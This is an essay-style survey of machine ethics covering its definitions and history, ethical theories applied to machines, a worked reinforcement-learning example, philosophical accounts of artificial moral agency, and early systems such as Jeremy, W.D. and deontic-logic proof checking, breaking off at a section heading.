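# Machine ethics: changing definitions of ethical behaviour and the late arrival of reinforcement learning in its surveys

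## What is machine ethics?

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines behave ethically towards people and other machines. It draws on computer science and moral philosophy, and ranges from essays on what a robot ought to do to working programs that choose between actions on moral grounds. Researchers often call a program or robot that takes moral considerations into account when it acts an artificial moral agent, though they disagree about what must happen inside a machine for it to count as one.

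The usual reason for working on machine ethics is that machines are becoming more autonomous. In the 2011 collection *Machine Ethics*, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe a trade-off. Nobody would feel comfortable letting machines work alone without ethical safeguards, but people who supervise a machine's every move lose the benefit of having it. Much of the field's early vocabulary comes from the Andersons.

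For years researchers mostly gave machines moral principles that people had already written down. Newer work often uses reinforcement learning (RL), which trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews this newer work and reports that earlier reviews, which cover research up to 2020, tend to leave out RL agents. Definitions of machine ethics differ, and how serious this omission is depends partly on the definition.

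### Machine ethics and the ethics of AI

Anderson and Anderson's *How Machines Can Advance Ethics* distinguishes machine ethics from computer ethics, which traditionally deals with how humans use machines. Whether a care home should buy a robot, and whether the robot may film residents, are questions about the people who build and use AI. What the robot should do when a resident refuses her pill is a question for machine ethics, because the robot has to remind her again, leave her alone or phone a nurse.

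Most writers now treat machine ethics as one part of the larger field of AI ethics. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) uses "AI ethics" as the umbrella term for machine ethics and for algorithmic fairness, transparency and accountability. These areas overlap. One of the paper's examples is a program that matches donated kidneys to patients. If it ranks patients by general health, it may push poorer patients down the list, since they are more likely to have other illnesses. This is both a fairness problem and a bad moral choice by a machine.

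The names for the field vary too. *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (Wallach, 2007) lists machine ethics, machine morality, artificial morality and computational morality as names for one subject. Roboethics usually means the ethics of how humans design, use and treat robots, but some authors use it for the machines' own conduct. "Computational ethics" is often a synonym for machine ethics, though Awad and colleagues also use it for the study of human moral judgement in algorithmic terms. Value alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, overlaps with all of these but has its own literature.

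### Three definitions

The earliest of the three definitions comes from *Towards Machine Ethics*, a 2004 workshop paper by the Andersons and Chris Armen. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) quote it in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, where the discipline is "concerned with the consequences of machine behavior toward human users and other machines". The word "consequences" is an odd choice for a field that is supposed to be open to every moral theory. Many people would say that a robot did wrong if it lied to a patient, even if the lie happened to do no harm. "Human users" is also narrow, since it excludes a pedestrian in front of a self-driving car.

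By 2007 the definition no longer mentioned "consequences". Vishwanath and colleagues take theirs from *The status of machine ethics*, Anderson and Anderson's (2007) report on an early symposium, according to which the field deals with "the behaviour of machines towards human users and other machines". This now covers the harmless lie, but it still leaves out the pedestrian, who is not a user. It also doesn't require the behaviour to be good, so a researcher who merely recorded how machines treat people would satisfy it. Awad and colleagues list that work as a separate field, machine behaviour.

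A second article from the same year, *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2007), partly addresses this by giving the field the goal of *ensuring* that the behaviour of machines towards users, "and perhaps other machines as well", is ethically acceptable. The definition leaves open who has to find the behaviour acceptable and whether the machine itself must hold any moral principle.

The third definition comes from a survey. *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the field as "implementing and ensuring the moral behaviours of cognitive machines", where the machines start from ethical theories and rules they have been given. The word "implementing" makes the field a form of engineering. The definition no longer lists the affected parties, so it doesn't exclude the pedestrian. The bigger change is that the ethics exists before the machine does, and somebody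 gives it to the machine. The definition doesn't say who, which Zhong and colleagues count among the field's unsettled questions.

A strict reading of the 2025 wording would also exclude a machine that learns its conduct from examples or rewards with no stated theory behind it. Zhong and colleagues evidently do not read it so strictly, because their survey has categories for datasets, supervised learning and RL. The clause still matters for RL, because most of the RL papers that Vishwanath and colleagues reviewed never stated their ethical specification explicitly. Their review defines the field simply as the study of how autonomous systems can accomplish ethical behaviour.

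### Where the field began

The phrase "machine ethics" is older than the field. Mitchell Waldrop called for "a theory and practice of machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987. In the philosopher Peter Danielson's book *Artificial Morality* (1992), simple programs play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published an article on how one might build an artificial moral agent, which covered both the conflicts between moral theories and the computing problems each theory raises.

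Sources disagree on which meeting founded the field, though all the candidates were meetings of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The Andersons and Armen gave their 2004 paper at an AAAI workshop on agent organisations. Vishwanath and colleagues date the field's rapid growth from "a 2006 AAAI Workshop on Machine Ethics" and cite the Andersons' 2007 report, but the abstract of that report describes the AAAI 2005 Fall Symposium on Machine Ethics. The 2005 date also appears in the bibliography of Tolmeijer and colleagues, which lists a paper on a utilitarian robot in *Papers from the 2005 AAAI Fall Symposium*, and in a biographical note in Anderson and Anderson's *Robot be good*, which mentions "the first international symposium on machine ethics".

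So the first meeting on machine ethics itself was probably held in 2005. The 2006 date may come from *IEEE Intelligent Systems*, which ran a special issue on machine ethics that year. AAAI still hosts such meetings. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues (2026) organised one in Singapore in January 2026, on formal methods and what they call emergent machine ethics.

### Four theories on the subway

To build a machine that behaves ethically, someone has to define ethical behaviour. Philosophers call the study of what is right normative ethics, and the study of what people believe and do descriptive ethics. Machine ethics draws on both, but its standard theories are normative. Tolmeijer and colleagues introduce three of these theories by considering why it is good for a woman to help an elderly man whom teenagers are harassing on the subway.

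A consequentialist looks at the results. The man escapes pain and humiliation, and this outweighs the fun that the teenagers lose. The best-known version is utilitarianism, which tells us to maximise overall well-being. Act utilitarians apply the test to each single act, while rule utilitarians apply it to general rules and then follow the rules. The act version looks easy to program, and the Andersons' 2007 *AI Magazine* article gives a formula for it:

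Total net pleasure = Σ (intensity × duration × probability), summed over everyone affected.

Intensity runs from 2 down to −2, and the machine picks the action with the highest total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying seated on the subway scores zero. If the woman steps in, the man gets relief of intensity 2 for ten minutes with probability 0.9, which makes 18. Three teenagers each lose a mild amusement, intensity −1, for the same time and with the same probability, which makes −27. The total is −9, so she should stay in her seat. If the man's humiliation would have lasted an hour, his share rises to 108 and the total to 81, so she should get up. The verdict depends on how long a period somebody decided to count. Tolmeijer and colleagues list this as a basic difficulty of consequentialist machines, since a designer must choose how far in time and how widely to trace the effects.

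A deontologist asks whether the act accords with a moral rule or duty. The woman fulfilled the duty to help people in distress. On many deontological views, her intention matters too. Tolmeijer and colleagues describe a man who means to mislead a colleague about the shortest way to work but, being badly informed, tells her the truth; a follower of Kant would still call his act wrong. Rules suit computers well until two of them conflict, as "help people in distress" and "do not start a fight in a crowded carriage" may. The programmer then has to rank the two or write an exception, and each exception makes the rule longer.

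Virtue ethics focuses on the person rather than the act. The woman showed benevolence and courage, as a good person would have in her place. It is hard to say what a machine's character would be, and one good act would not establish it, because the reasons behind the act also count. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that builders of ethical machines had rarely used virtue ethics.

Particularists distrust general principles altogether and treat moral rules as rules of thumb. Tolmeijer and colleagues do not take their subway scene this far, but the "teenagers" could be the man's grandsons and this could be how the family jokes, or the man could be frightened of the woman. Each detail can change what the others mean, so a particularist would want to see the whole case before judging it. A particularist machine would need either training on every possible situation, which is impossible, or a way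 to extend its judgement to new cases without generalising. Some researchers have tried to approximate this with neural networks.

The Andersons' *AI Magazine* article favours a mixture of duties that can override one another, some about consequences and some about justice and rights. They take this idea from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who left no procedure for resolving conflicts between duties, which a machine needs.

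### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid

Choosing an ethical theory does not settle how to build it into a machine. In *Artificial Morality*, Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) sorted the ways of doing this into three approaches, which most later surveys have kept. Their abstract describes the modest goal of designing agents "to act as if they are moral agents", which leaves aside whether a machine could be one.

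Suppose that a transport company wants a station robot that responds to harassment. In a top-down approach, people state the ethical theory or the rules, and the robot applies them. For example, a rule might tell it to call staff if someone is in distress and staff are near. This makes the robot's behaviour predictable, but translating loose human knowledge into exact instructions can lose a good deal of that knowledge.

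In a bottom-up approach, the robot learns how to respond. The company might show it thousands of past incidents, each labelled with the right response, or let it practise in a simulator and score the results. Nobody has to write the rule, but the labels must be consistent, and the robot may learn the wrong lesson (that shouting means harassment, say) or fail in a situation unlike those in its training.

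Hybrid approaches combine the two, for instance a fixed ban on using force together with a learned sense of when to step in. In *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), Colin Allen argued that both are necessary because an agent can ask only some moral questions before it acts, and has to come back to them afterwards and adjust its response for the next time. He added that the field was a long way from building anything so sophisticated.

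The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. Zhong and colleagues admit that the line between bottom-up and hybrid approaches depends on who draws it. Tolmeijer and colleagues treat case-based reasoning, in which a program compares a new situation with stored ones, as mostly a top-down method, whereas Zhong and colleagues classify it as bottom-up.

### Reinforcement learning on six squares

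Tolmeijer and colleagues class reinforcement learning as a bottom-up technique. The agent acts, receives a number, and gradually changes its behaviour to get higher numbers. Unlike a system that learns from labelled examples, it is never shown the right answer.

In another example, the care-home robot is on a floor of six squares. It starts on A and has to carry a tray to C. It can move one square at a time up, down, left or right.

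| A (start) | B | C (goal) |
|---|---|---|
| D | E | F |

The *state* is the situation the agent is in, here the robot's square. An *action* is one of its moves. The *reward* is the number it receives after each action. In this example, every move subtracts 1 and reaching C adds 10, so the last move has a reward of 9. A person usually writes the reward function, the rule that assigns these numbers. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state, such as "on A, go right". In the standard mathematical model, a Markov decision process, the chances of each next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

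The *value* of a state, V(s), is the total reward that the agent can expect from there on if it keeps to its policy. (This version counts later rewards in full, though many count them for less.) With the best policy, B has a value of 9, because one move finishes the job, and D has a value of 7. Researchers also score each action in each state, and write this as Q(s, a). Going right from A gives a reward of −1 and leads to B, so it scores 8. Going down leads to D and scores 6, so the best policy is to go right.

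The robot knows none of this at the start. In Q-learning, a common method, it keeps a table of scores that all begin at zero, tries moves, and corrects the table after each one:

new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [reward + best Q in the next state − old Q(s, a)]

The number α sets the size of the correction, and here it is 0.5. On its first trip the robot goes right twice. The move from A to B earns a reward of −1 and the scores at B are still zero, so the score for "right from A" falls to −0.5. The move from B to C earns 9, so "right from B" rises to 4.5. On the second trip the robot again goes right from A. Because "right from B" now has a score of 4.5, "right from A" rises from −0.5 to 1.5. After many trips, including some down the other route, the scores settle at 8 and 6. In a game such as chess, a table like this would be far too large, so deep RL replaces it with a neural network.

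If a resident's half-finished jigsaw is on square B, the robot will roll over it, because the reward function doesn't account for jigsaws. A designer can add a penalty for entering B. With a penalty of 5, the short way scores 3 and the detour through D, E and F scores 6, so the robot learns to go round. With a penalty of 1, the short way scores 7 and the robot wrecks the jigsaw. The two routes tie at a penalty of 2. In this example, a person decided that the jigsaw mattered and by how much, as in a top-down system, and the robot worked out the route by trial and error. Vishwanath and colleagues describe RL work in machine ethics as mostly bottom-up and sometimes hybrid.

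## What makes a machine an ethical agent?

The robot on the six squares can learn to go round the jigsaw, but its table of scores contains nothing about jigsaws or the resident who was working on one. Some philosophers would call this robot a modest sort of ethical agent, while others would deny that it is an agent at all. Moor (2006), in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics*, warned that it is hard to say whether machine ethics exists without first agreeing on what counts as machine ethics. He noted that one could even argue that it obviously exists, because humans are machines and have ethics.

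### Four accounts and one robot

The accounts are easier to compare using a simpler robot as an example. Every morning at eight, it brings a care-home resident her blood-pressure pill. If she refuses, it asks again after ten minutes, and if she refuses a second time, it phones a nurse. A programmer chose these numbers, and the robot never changes them.

Moor (2007), a philosopher at Dartmouth College, describes four kinds of ethical agent in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*. An *ethical impact agent* is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine, for example, checks the account before it pays out. An *explicit ethical agent* can process ethical information about many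 situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. A *full ethical agent* also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (mental states that are about something), as a normal adult human does.

One machine can belong to more than one kind. The pill robot is an impact agent, since it affects whether the resident takes her medicine, and an implicit agent, since somebody designed the phone call to protect her. It isn't an explicit agent, because it never weighs her health against her right to refuse, and it would phone the nurse just as promptly if the pill were a vitamin tablet. In a 2009 magazine version, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor wrote that aiming for implicit agents is "to be content with too little" and that aiming for full agents is too ambitious for now. He wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, though he thought they were still some distance away.

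In their 2008 book *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen rated machines on two scales, autonomy and sensitivity to moral considerations, instead of sorting them into kinds. As Vishwanath and Slavkovik summarise it in *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?*, a machine that is low on both scales has *operational morality*, and human beings, at the top of both, have full moral agency. Between them are machines with *functional morality*, which have moderate autonomy, can recognise morally important situations and make acceptable choices in them. The pill robot works alone for most of the morning, but it belongs near the operational end because a refusal is the only morally relevant thing it can detect.

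The middle category is hard to define. Vishwanath and Slavkovik put self-driving cars in it because the cars' vision software can assess dangers and calculate good routes. That seems generous, because if a car brakes for a child and for a fallen branch by the same process, it may be sensitive only to obstacles and not to anything moral.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, instead defend a "mind-less morality", which doesn't require free will, mental states or responsibility. To be an agent, a system must be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). It is a moral agent if it can also do things that cause moral good or evil. Suppose that two carers, one human and one artificial, treat a hospital patient, and that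 one kills her whereas the other cures her. An observer who sees only their actions cannot tell which carer is human, so on this view both are moral agents.

Whether something is an agent also depends on which features the observer is looking at, which Floridi and Sanders call the *level of abstraction*. Their best example is Menace, a machine that the computer scientist Donald Michie built from about 300 matchboxes to play noughts and crosses. Each box stands for a position on the board and holds coloured beads for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random to choose the move. After a loss he removes a bead for each move played, and after a win he adds more, so Menace learns from reward much as the robot on the six squares does. An observer who watches a whole tournament sees a player whose strategy changes, and therefore an agent, but one who also sees the beads and the instructions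 for moving them finds a single fixed rule and no agent.

The pill robot responds to refusals, and its clock changes its state without any outside stimulus, so it is interactive and autonomous in this thin sense. But its rules never change, so it isn't an agent and can't be a moral one. This is surprising because, of the accounts, this one has the fewest requirements about minds. Its test for good and evil is just as strict. An agent is good if all its actions respect a certain threshold and evil if any action violates it, so a machine that failed one patient in twenty years of service would count as evil.

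In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma starts from accountability. He defines an agent as a being with intentional mental states that lead to acts, so a dog is an agent but a tree is not. A moral agent must also choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand moral rules well enough to apply them correctly in clear cases. If A injects B with a drug that makes B uncontrollably angry, B has not freely chosen what he does next. Understanding the rules requires having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", accepting basic principles such as the one against harming people, noticing which facts bring a rule into play, and seeing that setting fire to a person falls under the rule against murder.

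Himma thinks it reasonable to suppose that all this presupposes consciousness, since praise and punishment make sense only for beings that can feel pride or shame. By that standard, the pill robot doesn't qualify, whatever its ethics. Moor answers this kind of argument by pointing out that a chess program plays well without consciousness or free will, because it gets the right information and processes it properly. The comparison works for making moral decisions, but it doesn't settle whether a machine can be accountable for them, since nobody needs to blame a chess program for a bad move.

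Suppose the manufacturer updates the robot so that it records refusals, finds that the resident is more willing after breakfast, and moves its visit to nine.

| Account | Robot with a fixed timetable | Robot that learns when to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Moor | Implicit ethical agent | Implicit ethical agent |
| Wallach and Allen | Operational morality | Operational morality, with a little more autonomy |
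| Floridi and Sanders | Not an agent | Moral agent to the resident, but not to an engineer who reads the code |
| Himma | Not a moral agent | Not a moral agent |

The update makes the robot a moral agent by Floridi and Sanders's criteria, which include adaptability, because a badly timed pill can do harm. It makes little difference to Moor's classification, since the robot has learned nothing about ethics, only about breakfast. A different update, which let the robot weigh the importance of the medicine against the resident's wishes, would move it towards explicit agency and functional morality. If the weights stayed fixed, however, the robot would not meet Floridi and Sanders's criteria.

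Himma's dispute with Floridi and Sanders is partly about words. As Tolmeijer and colleagues explain, Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility. A machine is accountable for a good or evil act if it is the source of the act, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. Floridi and Sanders can therefore agree with Himma that blaming a machine that lacks those states is pointless, and still call it a moral agent. Himma uses "accountable" and "responsible" as synonyms, so for him no machine could be one without being the other.

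### The line between implicit and explicit

Nobody is close to building a full ethical agent, so for engineers the most important boundary is the one between implicit and explicit agents. Moor thought the difference might sometimes be only a matter of degree. Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018) tried to make the distinction precise in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*. They object that Moor defines it by a machine's internal reasoning, which is of little use to a regulator because complex software is often impossible to inspect. They also object that he never defines "ethical". In their version, the word refers to a concrete set of expectations people have of the machine, whatever moral theory might justify them.

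A machine fulfils an expectation implicitly if it cannot violate it. A toaster that electrocutes somebody has malfunctioned, and nobody accuses it of murder. An explicit agent relies on its own decisions to do what people expect. An outside observer can recognise one if a theory of which actions are ethical partly predicts what the machine does, and does so better than any other known theory, but nobody can guarantee that the machine will always choose one of those actions.

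Dyrkolbotn and colleagues illustrate the difference between implicit and explicit ethical agents with a robotic floor cleaner in a house with a toddler and a staircase. If the maker can prove that the cleaner will never push the child down the stairs, it is an implicit agent. If there is no proof, but the best theory of its behaviour is that it avoids such accidents, it is an explicit agent, and there should be a good excuse if it does push the child. They give the less reliable machine the higher status because many important norms are too vague for guarantees. People may want a self-driving car to break a traffic rule if this greatly reduces the risk of a serious accident, and nobody can list all such cases in advance.

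The distinction between implicit and explicit agents also matters in law. Ordinary product liability can deal with harm done by an implicit agent, because the harm is evidence of a defect. For explicit agents, the paper recommends something closer to the standard of due care that courts apply to people.

The paper also gives a formal definition, which fits the pill robot quite well. Let *A* be the set of actions open to the robot after a refusal, say asking again, phoning the nurse and hiding the pill in the resident's porridge. Three subsets of *A* matter:

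- *G*β contains the actions that people permit.
- *G*α contains the actions that the robot, or in practice its developer, treats as permitted.
- *C* contains the actions that would show the robot to be defective, because the maker has promised that it won't do them. No action is in both *C* and *G*β.

The robot is *implicitly* ethical if people regard all the actions in *G*α as ethically equivalent, every action outside *G*α is in *C*, and every action in *G*α is also in *G*β.

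A machine must meet different requirements to be *explicitly* ethical. If *G*α contains an action, it must contain every action that people regard as equivalent to it. If *G*β contains an action, it must contain every action that the robot regards as equivalent to it. (*A* \ *G*β) \ *C* must not be empty, so the robot can do at least one forbidden thing that the maker has not promised to prevent.

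Suppose that people permit asking again and phoning and consider them equally good, and that the robot groups the actions in the same way. If the maker promises that the robot will never hide a pill, *C* contains hiding and the robot is an implicit agent. If the maker promises nothing, *C* is empty and the robot is an explicit agent. No machine can be both in the same situation, because *C* contains every forbidden action for an implicit agent, but there must be at least one forbidden action outside *C* for an explicit agent.

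The two robots in this example can run identical code and differ only in the maker's promise. This is hard to accept as a description of the machine, though it is less strange as a guide to liability, the paper's main concern. Dyrkolbotn and colleagues call their classification preliminary. They leave autonomy out of the formal definition because it is so hard to formalise, but telling the two robots apart would probably require some condition on autonomy.

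### A policy shaped only by reward

The pill robot could also learn its whole routine by reinforcement learning. Its designers might give it points when the resident takes her medicine, with more points for more important medicines, and subtract points when it upsets her. After training, they switch off the learning and install the finished policy in the care home, where the robot no longer uses the reward function.

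The designers did the ethical thinking when they wrote the reward function, and much of it is hard to recover from the policy. Suppose a resident refuses heart medicine she badly needs. Taking it is worth 10 points, but asking again would distress her, which subtracts 8, so asking again scores 2. Another resident refuses a vitamin tablet worth 2 points and doesn't mind being asked again, so asking again also scores 2. A nurse would see a painful conflict in the first case and little of concern in the second, but no one could tell from the scores alone which moral considerations went into them.

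A trained policy looks like an implicit agent, but Moor's texts do not quite settle the matter. He says that implicit agents get their built-in virtue from specific programming and hardware, not from habit, and a trained policy is rather like a habit. He also allows that a neural network might acquire ethical insights through training. In the 2007 article, an explicit agent will have general principles, "or at least act as if it had" them, so a policy that dealt sensibly with unfamiliar conflicts might qualify without containing any principles. In the 2009 version, Moor drops the "as if" and requires the principles themselves.

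Dyrkolbotn and colleagues start with a firmer rule. A machine that receives a table of numbers for the possible outcomes and calculates how to maximise utility is only an implicit agent. The same is true if it infers the numbers itself, as long as the inference involves no autonomy. Their other criteria, however, divide trained policies into three groups. Engineers can check the policy for six squares in every state and guarantee what it will do, so it is implicit. They can't do this for a large neural network in a busy care home. If some ethical theory predicts the network's behaviour well, the robot is explicit. If no such theory exists, the robot is neither, because Dyrkolbotn and colleagues consider such a learning system autonomous enough to be an explicit agent but not ethical enough. The classification then depends on how well people understand the policy, so two robots with the same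 reward function could fall into different groups.

It may also matter whether the robot is still learning. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a reply to Floridi and Sanders, imagines agents that act according to a table and distinguishes the user's view of them from the designer's. If the agent cannot modify its table, it is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for what it does. A policy that no longer learns is such a table. A robot that kept learning among the residents would modify its table, and the paper asks whether such an agent could become so autonomous that its designer would no longer be responsible.

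The most workable test is whether the machine represents ethical principles or values and uses them to decide. By that test, a policy is an implicit ethical agent if those principles appear only in the reward used to train it. A network might form an internal representation of distress or consent during training, but somebody would have to find it and show that it affects the network's decisions. A robot that keeps a separate ethical score and consults it before each action has a better claim to be an explicit ethical agent. The distinction can affect which systems a survey covers, since Tolmeijer and colleagues included only those that are "explicitly sensitive to ethical variables" in theirs.

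### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

Some critics think it is a mistake to call machines ethical agents. Johnson and Miller (2008) responded to Floridi and Sanders in *Un-making artificial moral agents*. One worry about Floridi and Sanders's method is that a level of abstraction that leaves out the code also leaves out the people who wrote it. A resident who sees only a robot that adapts to her may blame it for a missed dose when a programmer set the wrong limit. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's "weaker" ethical agents are not agents at all. Brey (2014) would call machines "moral factors", parts of a network that have moral implications, without attributing moral agency to them. Both the pill robot and the pill box fit this description.

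Other critics object to the project itself. The best-known attack is by Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins (2019), and Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied to this kind of criticism in 2021. *Artificial Moral Agents*, by Reiter, Norman and colleagues, reviews both sides. Supporters often say moral machines are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals and onto roads, where their decisions have moral weight. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject this argument, as well as the claim that machines are becoming so complex that they need moral reasoning. They think designers should concentrate on safety, and that people will never all agree on which ethical theory to program.

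Formosa and Ryan answer that disagreement makes the task harder but not impossible. People disagree about human decisions as well, and nobody concludes that humans should stop making them. In their view, the case for a moral machine rests on the consequences of using it, not on whether each of its decisions is correct. This reply is only partly convincing, because judging the machine by its consequences sides with consequentialists, and whether they are right is one of the disagreements Formosa and Ryan needed to address.

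Their argument about disagreement in general is stronger. The pill robot has to do something when the resident refuses, and the programmer who settled on two refusals has already taken a position on how far to respect her wishes. Someone has to make such choices even if designers give up on moral agents. A critic can still say that the robot should phone the nurse at once and leave the decision to her. This would be safer in many cases, but the nurse may be busy with somebody who has fallen. In discussing autonomous cars, Tolmeijer and colleagues also argue that keeping a machine from acting is itself a moral choice, and that people lose whatever good the machine would have done.

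Responsibility is the most common topic in the papers that Reiter and colleagues reviewed. In one of them, Amanda Sharkey argues that people are always involved in creating or training a machine and cannot pass their responsibility on to it. This also applies to reinforcement learning, where somebody decided how many points to deduct for a resident's distress. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues warn that people who leave a moral decision to a machine may feel more distant from the decision's victims, even if they would have made the same decision themselves.

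A machine's moral competence is not by itself a reason to use it. Moor said that a robot might judge correctly what a woman should eat for her next meal, but she could still reasonably want to choose for herself. He thought the case for machines was better where people are biased or do badly, as in the distribution of aid after Hurricane Katrina.

Of the ten recent papers in the review by Reiter and colleagues, only Formosa and Ryan's openly supports developing artificial moral agents. Two oppose it, and the other seven are more or less neutral. The sample is small, and a single reviewer collected it by searching for phrases such as "robot moral agency" and following the references. The review also prioritized philosophical papers over technical ones, so it offers little evidence of what the engineers who build these systems think.

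### From "agent" to "ethical machine"

When Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed machine ethics systems in 2020, they avoided the word "agent". They objected that Moor sorts moral agents into four kinds without defining a moral agent, and that an autopilot, a standard example of his implicit kind, may not be an agent at all. They also rejected "autonomous" because its meaning varied between systems. They considered Himma's definitions and several others, but concluded that a survey of implementations was not the place to settle the question.

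They use "ethical machine" instead, for any machine that implements some form of ethical theory, implicitly or explicitly. They also leave degrees of agency and autonomy out of their classification, partly because the people who built the systems rarely discussed them. This lets them compare a robot with an advice program without deciding whether either acts. A difficulty remains because the new term depends on an ethical theory, and a designer who subtracts 5 points for a ruined jigsaw may have no theory in mind, only the thought that the resident would be upset.

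The new term has not replaced the old one. Zhong and colleagues still write of "an agent's decision-making process".

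## How did logic-based systems and agent architectures produce ethical behaviour?

The earliest ethical machines gave advice but controlled nothing. The Andersons and Chris Armen built two of them: Jeremy, which applies Jeremy Bentham's act utilitarianism, and W.D., which applies W. D. Ross's duties. Both apply their theory by calculating a sum. Later systems used logic to rule out actions, or put a moral check inside a robot's control software, and the meaning of "ethical" changed from one system to the next.

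### Jeremy and W.D.

Jeremy uses the formula from the subway example, which multiplies intensity, duration and probability, and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose a care-home resident refuses her pill and a nurse asks Jeremy what to do. The nurse enters three options and estimates how each would affect the resident and herself. Asking again would probably irritate the resident for an hour. Hiding the pill in her porridge would upset her for three hours if she found out. If the nurse leaves her alone, she may feel ill for six hours. The nurse's relief or worry lasts two hours. These numbers are invented.

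| Option | Resident | Nurse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | −1 × 1 × 0.8 = −0.8 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Hide the pill | −2 × 3 × 0.1 = −0.6 | 1 × 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Leave her alone | −2 × 6 × 0.1 = −1.2 | −1 × 2 × 0.5 = −1.0 | −2.2 |

Jeremy recommends hiding the pill. If the chance of discovery rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the total for hiding it falls to 0 and Jeremy recommends asking again instead. The ethical action is defined as the one with the highest total, so the deception counts against hiding the pill only to the extent that somebody is likely to suffer from it.

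W.D. can count the deception itself against the nurse. Anderson and Anderson note that no moral theory with a single principle has won general acceptance, and W.D. uses several principles, which Ross called *prima facie* duties because stronger ones can override them. They include fidelity (being honest and keeping promises), beneficence (doing good) and non-maleficence (not doing harm). W.D. takes a rating of how far each action satisfies or violates each duty, multiplies the rating by the weight of that duty, and adds up the results. With invented ratings from 2 to −2, the pill looks like this:

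| Option | Fidelity | Beneficence | Non-maleficence | Total, equal weights | Total, beneficence × 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Hide the pill | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Leave her alone | 1 | −2 | 1 | 0 | −4 |

With equal weights, W.D. recommends asking again. If beneficence counts three times as much, it recommends the porridge, as Jeremy does. "Ethical" now means the best balance of duties, which depends on the weights. W.D. could adjust its weights when a trainer disagreed with its answer, so it was partly a learning system. The Andersons like to quote Daniel Dennett's remark that "AI makes Philosophy honest", and W.D. is a fair example, because programming it required putting numbers on duties that a philosopher could simply say need balancing.

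### Acting only on proof

A low score in Jeremy or W.D. makes an action lose, but neither program can forbid one outright. Deontic logic can, because it adds symbols for obligation, permission and prohibition to ordinary logic. In the standard version, Ought(P) means that P ought to be the case, and P is permissible if it is not the case that Ought(not P). Two of its principles matter here:

- If Ought(P → Q) and Ought(P), then Ought(Q). The arrow means "if P, then Q".
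- If Ought(P), then it is not the case that Ought(not P). Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden.

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that robots should do only what software can prove permissible in such a logic. People first choose an ethical code and translate it into formulas. They add general facts about time, events and medical procedures, and local facts such as the hospital's floor plan. The software must then prove that each meaningful action is at least permissible. If it can't reach a verdict, the robot pauses while human overseers work out the answer.

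Bringsjord and colleagues do not favour any moral theory, so "ethical" means permissible under whatever code people chose. A hospital could use utilitarian rules for painkiller doses and strict duties for mercy killing. They prefer proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail in the next case. They also want the proofs written step by step, as mathematicians write them, so that the people overseeing the robot can follow them.

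Bringsjord and colleagues set their example in an imagined hospital of 2020. Robot R1 looks after a patient on life support, and robot R2 a patient who needs a very expensive painkiller. R1 could end the life support to obtain organs for five other people (*term*), and R2 could delay the painkiller to save money (*delay*). Standard deontic logic does not mention agents, so they use the philosopher John Horty's version, in which Ought(R1, P) means that R1 ought to see to it that P.

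They compare four codes. Under J, a harsh utilitarian code, R1 ought to end the life support, and J\* adds that R2 ought to delay the painkiller. Under O, R2 ought not to delay it, and O\* adds that R1 ought to keep the life support on. The best outcome is that both patients get their treatment. The derivation from O\* goes as follows:

1. O\* is in force (supposition).
2. If O\* is in force, then O is in force and Ought(R1, not *term*) (content of O\*).
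3. If O is in force, then Ought(R2, not *delay*) (content of O).
4. O is in force, and Ought(R1, not *term*) (from 1 and 2).
5. Ought(R2, not *delay*) (from 3 and 4).
6. R1 does not perform *term*, and R2 does not perform *delay* (from 4 and 5, if the robots meet their obligations).
7. If R1 does not perform *term* and R2 does not perform *delay*, the best outcome follows (description of the outcomes).
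8. The best outcome follows (from 6 and 7).

The same search fails for the other three codes. It fails for O because O contains nothing about R1, so nobody can prove that the life support stays on.

The sixth step is the weak one, because Bringsjord and colleagues assume there that the robots fulfil all "stringent" obligations, meaning those where a robot ought to see to it that it ought to do something. People have to establish that an obligation is stringent, using an interactive proof program. The derivation therefore shows what happens if the robots obey O\*, but not that the software in a particular robot will obey it.

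### A filter on lethal force

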